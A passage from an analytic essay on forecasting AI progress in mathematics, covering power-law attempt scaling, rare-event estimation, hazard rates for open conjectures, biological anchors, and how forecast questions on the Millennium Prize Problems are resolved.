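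*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. But after k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, then the share still unsolved is proportional to (1/k)^b, or k^(−b). The exponent b therefore measures how many very difficult problems the set contains. When nearly all the problems have been solved, −ln S is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the two formulas agree.

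Forecasters have too little data to apply this law to Erdős problems. Astra solved two of 68 problems with one attempt each, and a total of five after about three attempts each. Fitting the curve to those two points predicts that a hundred attempts at every problem, costing about $2 million in total, would solve 37% of them. The prediction would be 24% if Astra had solved four problems instead of five, and 48% if it had solved six. The extra attempts also had larger budgets, which the formula doesn't account for.

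The power law also assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved. A conjecture may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, or may need an idea that the model never produces. The curve then flattens out, which forecasters cannot predict from the early points.

### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with a related problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An AI company may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, but the public will then send it billions. The company wants to know whether any of those requests will make the model do something harmful, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, even if no test request did.

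A test that produces no harmful answers can't show how rare they are by counting, so the researchers estimated the probability that each test request would produce the behaviour. For a fixed piece of text, they could calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in it, even if the model would almost never write that text. They then used only the highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum would grow with more requests. In effect, the method assumes that −ln p, where p is the maximum probability, falls as a power of the number of requests.

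Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a probability p = 0.0006% of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has p = 0.25%. Then −ln p has fallen from 12 to 6. If another hundredfold increase in requests halves it again, the most dangerous of a million will have −ln p = 3, or a 5% chance of producing the behaviour. The average probability over all requests could still be tiny, so measuring the average would not have revealed this risk.

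Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method is harder to apply to mathematics, because too many different texts would prove the same theorem for anyone to add up their probabilities. The forecaster has to go back to sampling, and a few dozen samples can't distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

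### Dividing a task into steps

Another way to estimate a small probability is to break it into larger ones. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two methods for estimating the chance of success on long tasks that AI agents almost never complete.

In the milestone method, researchers divide the task into steps and measure how often the agent completes each one. If it fails a step, they complete the step for it so that they can test the next. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of the success rates for the steps. With five steps at 20% each, it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Measuring this directly would take thousands of attempts, while the milestone method takes only 100 if the agent tries each step 20 times. With four successes in 20 attempts at each step, the 95% range for the final estimate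 is about a factor of seven in either direction.

In the second method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes N possible actions at each difficult point and an expert picks the best one. The method assumes that without help the agent would have taken that action one time in N, so each choice multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/N. If the expert chooses from eight actions at five points, the estimate is one in 32,768.

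Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Both gave steadier estimates than counting successes, but both were biased. The milestone method underestimated the chance of success on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated it even more, on every task.

Both methods can underestimate an agent's chance of success. The milestone method misses successes in which the agent skips a milestone or recovers later from a failed step. The 1/N factor is too small whenever more than one of the proposed actions would have worked. If four of the eight were good at each of the five points, the agent's real chance was 0.5⁵, or 3%, about a thousand times the estimate. A forecaster should therefore not treat either number as an upper bound, especially when trying to show that a system is not yet dangerous. Højmark and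 colleagues recommend using better estimators from the large statistical literature on rare events.

A further difficulty in mathematical research is that usually nobody knows the steps until the problem has been solved. OpenAI's staff did something like the expert's job when they passed promising ideas between groups of agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the success doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded alone.

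### How long problems stay open

Forecasters usually know when famous problems were posed and solved, but not how many attempts were made. The natural quantity to estimate is therefore the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an open problem is solved. If the rate h is constant, the share of problems still open after t years is e^(−ht). The average wait is 1/h years, and half the problems are solved within (ln 2)/h years. At a rate of 1% a year, the average wait is 100 years, and half the problems are solved within about 69 years.

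In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate of this kind based on 18 solved problems. Readers objected that leaving out the unsolved ones makes mathematics look faster than it is. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, avoids this by using a Kaplan–Meier curve, which can include unsolved conjectures. If 100 conjectures reach age 50 unsolved and two are solved during the next year, the curve falls by 2% at that age. An open conjecture that is now 40 years old counts as unsolved up to age 40 and then leaves the data. Conjectures listed on Wikipedia gave a curve close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance each year that an open conjecture is solved.

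*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) used 144 conjectures, also from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved. In the simplest model that fitted, conjectures were solved at a constant rate of 1% a year. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other models but had too little data to tell them apart.

Neither study gives a rate for conjectures in general. Wikipedia lists famous problems, and a conjecture proved within a few years rarely has time to become famous. Old conjectures may also be easier to remember if someone eventually solved them. Hisano and Sornette stress another weakness in their data. The number of conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, and they concluded that this growth largely hides the true distribution of waiting times.

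They nevertheless ended by forecasting a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose answer it can quickly check. The figure equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years at a rate of 1% a year. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard rate, past years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises this to about 13%. The problem was still open in 2024.

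### The Millennium problems

Before September 2026, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture about three years after the Clay Institute announced the prizes, and the other six were still open after about 26 years. That is one solution in about 159 problem-years, or a hazard rate of 0.63% a year for each problem. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved in a given year was 1 − e^(−6/159), or just under 4%.

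In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland objects to starting the count in 2000 because the problems are much older than the prizes. Their average age is roughly 100 years, which would make about 700 problem-years. The table compares the resulting rate with the others.

| Source of the rate | Rate per problem | Chance of at least one of six in a year |
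|---|---|---|
| One solution since 2000 | 0.63% a year | 3.7% |
| One solution since the problems arose | 0.14% a year | 0.9% |
| Bergal | 0.59% a year | 3.5% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1% a year | 5.8% |

Counting from 2000 is better for this purpose. The Clay Institute chose seven problems that were still open in 2000, so none could have been solved earlier. Including the years before 2000 makes the estimated rate too low, because it adds waiting time in which no success was possible. Mayland's point is still a useful reminder that the problems were chosen for their difficulty.

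The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came 73 days apart in autumn 2026. At a rate of 0.63% a year, the chance of solving a given problem in a given three-month period is 0.16%. Six problems make 15 pairs, so the chance of solving two in the same period is about 15 × 0.0016², somewhat less than one in 20,000.

A rate based on one solution is very uncertain, but the forecast still looks poor after allowing for that uncertainty. Even at about 3.5% a year per problem, the top of the rate's 95% interval, the chance of two solutions in three months is only about one in 900. The three-month window was chosen afterwards, but correcting for this doesn't improve the forecast much either. At the original rate, the chance of two solutions that close together at any time in 26 years is still below 1%.

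### What a human rate leaves out

The sensible conclusion is that the rate had changed, even for a forecaster who had only slightly doubted the old one. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster had given a 1% chance that AI had raised the rate to two Millennium problems a year, and a 99% chance that the old rate still held. The probability of two solutions within three months is about 8% at the higher rate and about 0.004% at the old one. After seeing two solutions, the forecaster should put the chance of the higher rate at about 95%.

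The old rate measured what mathematicians had achieved with their own effort, so it could not be used to predict what would happen when a company assigned thousands of agents to a problem for several days. A better forecast would have added a second hazard rate for AI, estimated from other evidence, that rose as the models improved. Mayland did something like this informally when he gave weight to a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem.

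Less famous problems could have supplied some of that evidence. At 1% a year, we would expect about 0.17 solutions from 68 conjectures in three months. The Erdős set had 17 between August and the end of October, a hundred times as many. If the forecaster had multiplied the Millennium rate by the same factor on 29 October, the chance of another solution by 20 November would have risen from 0.2% to about 17%. The forecaster had no firm reason to expect the same factor for much harder problems, and the 17 solutions are far from independent because many came from a single release. Still, 17 events are much better evidence of a change than two.

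The new rate for Millennium problems is hard to estimate. Two solutions between January and early December 2026 give a rate of about two a year, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8. Counting only the three months from just before the first solution to just after the second would give eight a year, which exaggerates the pace. The two proofs are also better treated as one burst of progress than as independent events, because both depended on a recent jump in the models' ability and the two companies were competing.

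Counting attempts avoids having to choose a window. OpenAI's September attempts on the other five problems and the three known attempts on the Riemann Hypothesis together produced two successes in eight, which gives an interval of 3% to 65% for the success rate. Any unannounced failures would lower the rate, while the attempts that OpenAI cut short are weak evidence that the problems are hard.

Some later results don't add to the count. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), but this concerns the same Millennium problem as OpenAI's proof. In October, OpenAI announced a significant step towards a third problem, Yang–Mills, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning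 fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the work in November, and that the main insights seem to have come from human physicists. Such a step probably makes a full solution more likely, but a hazard rate doesn't count it.

The four problems that remain may also be harder for AI than the two it solved. When problems differ in difficulty, the easier ones tend to be solved first. Astra, for example, quickly solved two Erdős problems and then failed 172 times on 56 others. A forecaster who applies the pace of autumn 2026 to P versus NP assumes that it resembles the problems already solved. The only direct evidence so far is that OpenAI tried it in September and announced no proof.

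## Forecasting tasks at which no system has yet succeeded

If every AI system has failed at a task, forecasters can use the record to put an upper bound on the success rate, but they have no trend to extend. They can instead estimate what the task would require, such as a certain amount of computation or training data, and when developers will have it. Some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI are based on this kind of first-principles reasoning.

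### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better way to forecast progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they can't do, or do very badly, he prefers reasoning from first principles. He also expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do, so a forecaster who only extrapolates will underestimate those gains.

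His evidence is mostly historical. In an influential 2013 study, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning made such rules unnecessary. Economists then came to see AI as a source of cheap predictions, which described the systems of the mid-2010s well but not the later ones that write text and code. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics.

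These examples show that people draw up too narrow a list of future abilities. They are weaker evidence against fitting a curve to a score, because none of the forecasters in them did that. Erdil also gives fewer examples of first-principles forecasts, and the most famous, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, has not yet been settled.

Erdil's most detailed criticism is of a 2024 paper in which the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting costs by 15% raises productivity on these tasks by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a forecast for slightly better language models, but objects that it holds the list of tasks fixed for ten years.

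His claim about tasks that AI can already do needs a qualification. AI systems could already solve a few FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, yet both of the simple curves fitted earlier fell far short on that benchmark. Extrapolation did better with Epoch's general index, so the breadth of the data may matter as much as whether systems have begun to succeed.

For tasks that people can do and AI can't, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, or a total of about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. A system with that much computation, a human's lifetime of data and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's should match human ability. Developers already have the computation and, for most tasks, the data, so Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm.

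Thermodynamic limits imply that evolution used at most about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find its algorithm. Erdil estimates that developers have used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far, and expects this to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He treats each order of magnitude up to the ceiling as equally likely to be the one that is enough. Starting from 10³⁰, a thousandfold increase covers three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the probability should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

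Erdil's 20% mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the size of the search. Nobody has measured that size, so the even spread is an assumption. Starting from 10²⁶ instead gives 16%, and lowering the ceiling to 10⁴⁰ gives 30%. The calculation also counts all of developers' computation as a search for better algorithms, although much of it goes into training and running models with known ones.

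### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is a report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the computation needed to train "transformative AI", roughly a model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. She then compares that requirement with the computation developers will be able to afford. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

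F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches that a model with P parameters needs, where K and α come from studies of how training data grows with model size. Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses.

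She also applies the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person does. For an hour of experience per attempt, 10¹¹ operations per second and three billion parameters, the formula gives 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore uses three ranges for it and three other comparisons with biology. The table gives the median requirement for each of the six with 2020 algorithms, and the probability she assigns to it.

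| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
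| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Projections of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress turn these requirements into dates. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*.

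The median now looks late to most forecasters, and Alexander's later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributes this mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a benchmark. Alexander puts her assumed rate at about 30% a year and the measured rate at 200%. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where people have not yet used up the easy improvements.

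In a simplified calculation, changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast by about six years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. In Epoch's later data, as Alexander quotes them, physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. At those rates, the gap closes in about 11 years, by 2031. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year, it takes about 17 years.

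Other forecasters kept Cotra's requirement and changed the rest. Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model does this by estimating the gap in effective computation between automating 20% of research tasks and all of them. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the original method was nearly right, but he is judging it by its agreement with other current forecasts, and nobody yet knows whether 2030 is correct.

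Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizon, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of general intelligence. This seems to confuse the length of tasks a trained model can do, which METR measures, with how long training must wait for useful feedback, which is Cotra's H. A model that learned mainly from short tasks might still handle long ones, and Cotra lists this as a reason H could be small.

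Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra more narrowly for using single values for algorithmic progress and price trends instead of ranges, which he said made her forecast overconfident. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

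Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of Cotra's report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If even the anchor requiring the most compute becomes affordable this century, a forecaster has some reason to doubt that AI will take much longer. This argument holds even if the report's median is far off, but it depends on Cotra's judgement that there is a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough.

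### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use a test of imitation as their benchmark rather than the human brain. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. They define a model's k-performance as the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling the two apart. In their example, if a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program, the program should play about as well as a grandmaster, because few games last that long.

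For language models, the calculation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the part of L that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, G = L − E, measures how far the model's predictions differ from human text. G is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a human or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76/G tokens on average.

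Human judges miss much of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a "slowdown" factor s, which gives k ≈ 1.76 × s/G. If G is 0.001 and s is 50, an expert would need about 88,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The forecaster chooses the k that a task requires, solves for G, and uses the scaling law to find how much computation would reach that value of G.

Epoch's staff estimate that the slowdown is between about 10 and 290, and that transformative AI needs a k between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens (15th to 85th percentiles). With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the middle of both ranges gives roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

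The computation required is extremely sensitive to k, the amount of indistinguishable text. Under the same constants, increasing k tenfold requires about three million times as much computation, so moving from the low to the high estimate of k adds nearly 11 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu themselves consider k a larger uncertainty than the scaling law.

The scaling law still deserves more suspicion than the method allows for. The middle estimates require G, the gap the method tries to predict, to fall to about 0.0045. Hoffmann and colleagues put E, the irreducible loss, at about 1.69, so an error of 1% in E would be nearly four times as large as that gap.

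The result is an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A superhuman Go program, for example, plays moves that show it isn't human. Barnett makes the same point in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, where he denies that developers will need to train models to copy people exactly. The bound fails if scaling slows, and Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists continued scaling among the method's key assumptions.

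Researchers can test the method on smaller tasks, which is an advantage over biological anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest predicting the computation needed for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with what developers used. They also propose measuring the slowdown by timing volunteers as they try to recognise AI-written text. They had done neither when they published. Epoch AI later built an interactive version that produces dates, but warned that these did not represent its authors' overall views.

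### Moravec's paradox

Neither method relies on the assumption that tasks hard for people will also be hard for AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* illustrates the paradox with a chess robot, for which choosing a move is easier than moving the piece.

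Moravec thought this was because evolution had spent far longer improving the older skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that a skill must also have mattered a lot for survival and reproduction. Vision meets both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have refined it much. He suggests that people misjudge how hard these skills are because almost everyone sees and walks roughly equally well, and we tend to call a task easy when nobody is much better at it than anyone else.

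Erdil used this to forecast that AI would automate tasks earlier if the best people far outperform the typical person at them after similar training. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons later. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit his forecast well, as do the much shorter time horizons that METR found for visual computer work. But other explanations, such as proofs being easy to check, predict the same pattern, so the forecast's success doesn't establish the evolutionary explanation.

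According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), Narayanan considers the paradox neither true nor useful, and thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts. His objection is worth taking seriously partly because people remember the tasks that fit the paradox. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting the stock market is hard for both, but nobody cites either as evidence about the paradox. Erdil also rejects the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. It is safer to treat a task's difficulty for people as weak evidence, in either direction, of its difficulty for AI. A forecaster should not assume that AI will need another century to settle a conjecture because mathematicians have already spent one on it, or that AI will settle it easily because it is abstract.

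### Broad ability and a single theorem

Cotra gives proving a theorem as an example of a long-horizon task. A model might work for several subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result. Training a model to do mathematics this way would take about 10³⁸ FLOP. But she also describes training a model on short steps of reasoning and linking them into long deductions, which would take about 10³¹. At the growth rate in Epoch's data, the two estimates are about seven years apart.

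A more basic problem with forecasting a proof of a famous open conjecture is that the brain shows a task is possible only if somebody has done it. Erdil estimates that a mathematician's brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in ten years, so one could roughly add up the human effort behind a known proof. Before November 2026, the same sum for the Riemann Hypothesis would have measured only the effort spent on failed attempts. The direct approach has the same problem, because a model that perfectly imitated mathematicians' work on the hypothesis would have failed as they did.

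These methods could still have raised a forecaster's estimate. Cotra's definition of transformative AI includes an automated scientist that can do the hardest parts of research. If such a system would soon settle any given conjecture, her 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 is also the chance that AI settles the conjecture by about then. The rate at which humans had solved Millennium problems gave each one about a 7% chance of being solved over the same eleven years. Treating the two routes as independent gives a combined chance of about 16%. This estimate still leaves out the possibility that AI systems would help to prove great theorems before any of them had transformed the economy, which is what happened.

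The amount of work alone would not have made success likely. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes ran for at most 880,000 hours in total, or 440 human working years. If each agent worked only as well as a mathematician, and fifty mathematicians had been studying the problem full time, the agents did about as much work as those mathematicians would do in nine years. At the historical rate, that much work had a 5% chance of success. The agents were probably better than mathematicians, or the problem was closer to a solution than its history suggested.

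Estimates of required computation are better suited to forecasting broad ability than single results, because broad ability covers many tasks and misjudging one of them matters little. When a particular theorem will be proved depends on whether it is true, how close existing ideas are to a proof, and whether anyone decides to try. Earlier human work and a rival's progress both shaped OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, and no estimate of the brain's computing power could have included either. A forecaster using these methods in 2020 could reasonably have given AI a fair chance of solving some famous problem by the early 2030s, but would have had little basis for predicting which one.

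## Defining success so that a forecast can be settled

Someone has to decide whether a forecast event happened, and the wording of the question can affect that decision as much as anything AI systems do. One example is a question the Forecasting Research Institute asked more than a thousand people in 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems.

### The LEAP question

The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. In August and September 2025, 277 of these experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, 2025).

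The resolution rule in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to credibly report a solution found either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. Without such a report, the answer is no. Five mathematicians from the problem's field decide by majority vote whether the help was substantial, based on whether the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

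Five such mathematicians would probably say yes to the Riemann proof, since Levent Alpöge admits that Claude worked out parts he has not yet mastered. They could still disagree about the last condition, because its wording allows two readings. If Alessandro Masullo's unfinished human proof turns out to be correct, some mathematicians might say that people could have proved the hypothesis without AI. Others would answer that the statement concerns only the argument Claude helped to find.

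### The two-year rule

The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, noticed that "substantially assist" was subjective and allowed for the chance that the judges would read it generously. But the meaning of "solved" decided his forecast for 2027. He told the Forecasting Research Institute in an interview that he took it to mean that Clay says the problem is solved, and then looked up Clay's conditions. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

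A solution therefore had to be in print by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey, and Clay had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were over. Mayland put the chance at 2%, rising to 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was pleased to find the rule because it let him give an extreme probability with confidence. If the answer is no, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 on the Brier scale and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04, a hundred times worse.

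The Riemann proof shows how much this forecast differed from a forecast about mathematics. The Lean groups certified the proof in November 2026, but no journal had published a full account by early December, so the two years cannot end before December 2028. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as no, even though the proof appeared more than a year before the deadline. Someone who answered 60% because they expected an AI proof by 2027 would have been right about the mathematics but would score 0.36.

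The 2030 question could end the same way. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) adds steps after the two years. If Clay decides that a solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, who report "within a reasonable time". Mayland points out that seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof and Clay's announcement that it had met the conditions. With the same gap, Clay would not make its announcement about a paper published in 2027 until 2034.

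The LEAP rule allows readings other than Mayland's because it doesn't mention the prize. It requires a credible report by Clay that somebody has found a solution, which Clay could publish long before it awards any money. Clay has already described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" solved, and its president called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times. Neither statement clearly reports a solution, but a firmer one in 2027 might satisfy the rule.

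The Forecasting Research Institute can't resolve the doubt by asking Clay, because Clay's rules forbid it to accept requests to recognise a solution's status. Clay can also change its rules at any time, and it can relax its requirements for a publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. A forecaster in December 2026 therefore has to estimate how Clay will behave over the next thirteen months. Mayland's 2% still looks reasonable on the strict reading but much too low on the loose one, and the Institute would do well to say before the deadline which reading it will use.

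### Does the proof answer the stated problem?

Even a correct proof may answer a slightly different question from the one in the resolution rule. Under Clay's rules, a solution must settle the problem as officially described, and a paper on a closely related question doesn't count.

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them is enough to solve it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats in every direction. Under statements C and D, a smooth start and a smooth outside force can lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

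This matches the problem as written. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the description, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". The doubt is whether OpenAI answered the question most people had in mind, which was what a fluid does with no outside force acting on it. Scientific American called the outside force the "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem". Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved", though it may have been cautious because few people had yet read the proof.

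A and C can both be true, because a fluid might flow smoothly forever without an outside force and still break down under a carefully chosen one. OpenAI's proof therefore leaves A open. A breakdown without any force would prove C as well as disprove A, because zero force counts as a smooth force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed such a breakdown in November.

A forecaster who wrote "Will AI solve the Navier–Stokes problem?" in August 2026 would have had to choose between these meanings after the event, when everyone already knew who would benefit. Naming the statement by its letter would have avoided the choice. A question about "solving" the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, should also say which counterexamples count. Clay may decide that a counterexample settles the problem, or it may decide that the conjecture survives once mathematicians exclude a special case, and pay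 only a small award. The question should say whether the second outcome counts as a solution.

### Other tests for the same achievement

Other question writers have chosen different tests for an AI solution to a Millennium problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI system be "operating independently" and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. It also counts a proof that a problem is undecidable, which the LEAP question doesn't mention. Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people design, train or prompt the system, and accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission". No solution can qualify by the second route, because the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) doesn't take submissions.

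| Test | Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LEAP, using Clay's prize conditions | No, until December 2028 at the earliest |
| LEAP, accepting any clear statement by Clay | Depends on what Clay says |
| Metaculus | No, because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published it |
| Mantic | Not yet, and Alpöge's guidance may have gone beyond prompting |
| A Lean proof of the standard formal statement, found with AI help | Yes, since 21 November |

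None of these tests is wrong, but they define success differently. A reader who compares forecasts made under different tests may therefore mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement about AI.

Ordinary research has no prize committee, so a forecaster needs another judge. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two researchers behind the direct approach. Besiroglu wins if, by 2030, AI tools can autonomously produce papers that Litt judges comparable to the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave three-to-one odds, so he would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning.

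These terms measure something closer to research ability than a single famous theorem does, and they can be settled without a committee. But Litt is both a party and the judge, so Besiroglu has to trust his honesty and taste. The other conditions also exclude a lot. The Riemann proof fails the autonomy condition because Alpöge steered it. The Navier–Stokes proof could fail the cost condition, however good the paper is, because the computing cost several million dollars.

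Epoch AI rates the problems in its collection of open mathematical questions in advance by how significant a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. A forecaster can then ask when AI will first solve a problem with a given rating. Rating problems in advance prevents people from dismissing a result as unimportant after a machine has found it. However, a rating may prove too high if the problem turns out to have a short, uninteresting solution that everyone had overlooked.

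*Forward looking*, a blog post about AI's abilities at the end of 2026, predicts that AI systems will write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. It says what would show that the prediction was wrong, such as demonstrations that nobody can repeat. It excludes formal proofs in Lean, so the certificate for the Riemann proof doesn't help to settle the prediction. Although the prediction is clear, the post doesn't name anyone to judge it, and nobody seems likely to give a random sample of mathematicians the same hard problems and the same amount of time.

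### Clear rules in other fields

A rule can also be easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper counts if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI-related keywords. A program can count these papers, although the researchers who made the keyword list have not published it. But a medical paper that criticises AI counts the same as one that reports a treatment found with AI, so a forecaster could predict the share accurately and learn little about AI's contribution to medicine.

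LEAP's question about drugs has a delay much like that of the two-year rule. It asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Murphy and colleagues told forecasters in the background material that successful drugs took 10.5 years on average to get from the first clinical trial to approval. At that pace, a drug discovered with a new method and put into trials at the start of 2023 would reach the market around mid-2033. The answers for 2027 and 2030 therefore depend mainly on unusually fast trials and on how the judges classify drugs, and only slightly on how good AI is at discovering them.

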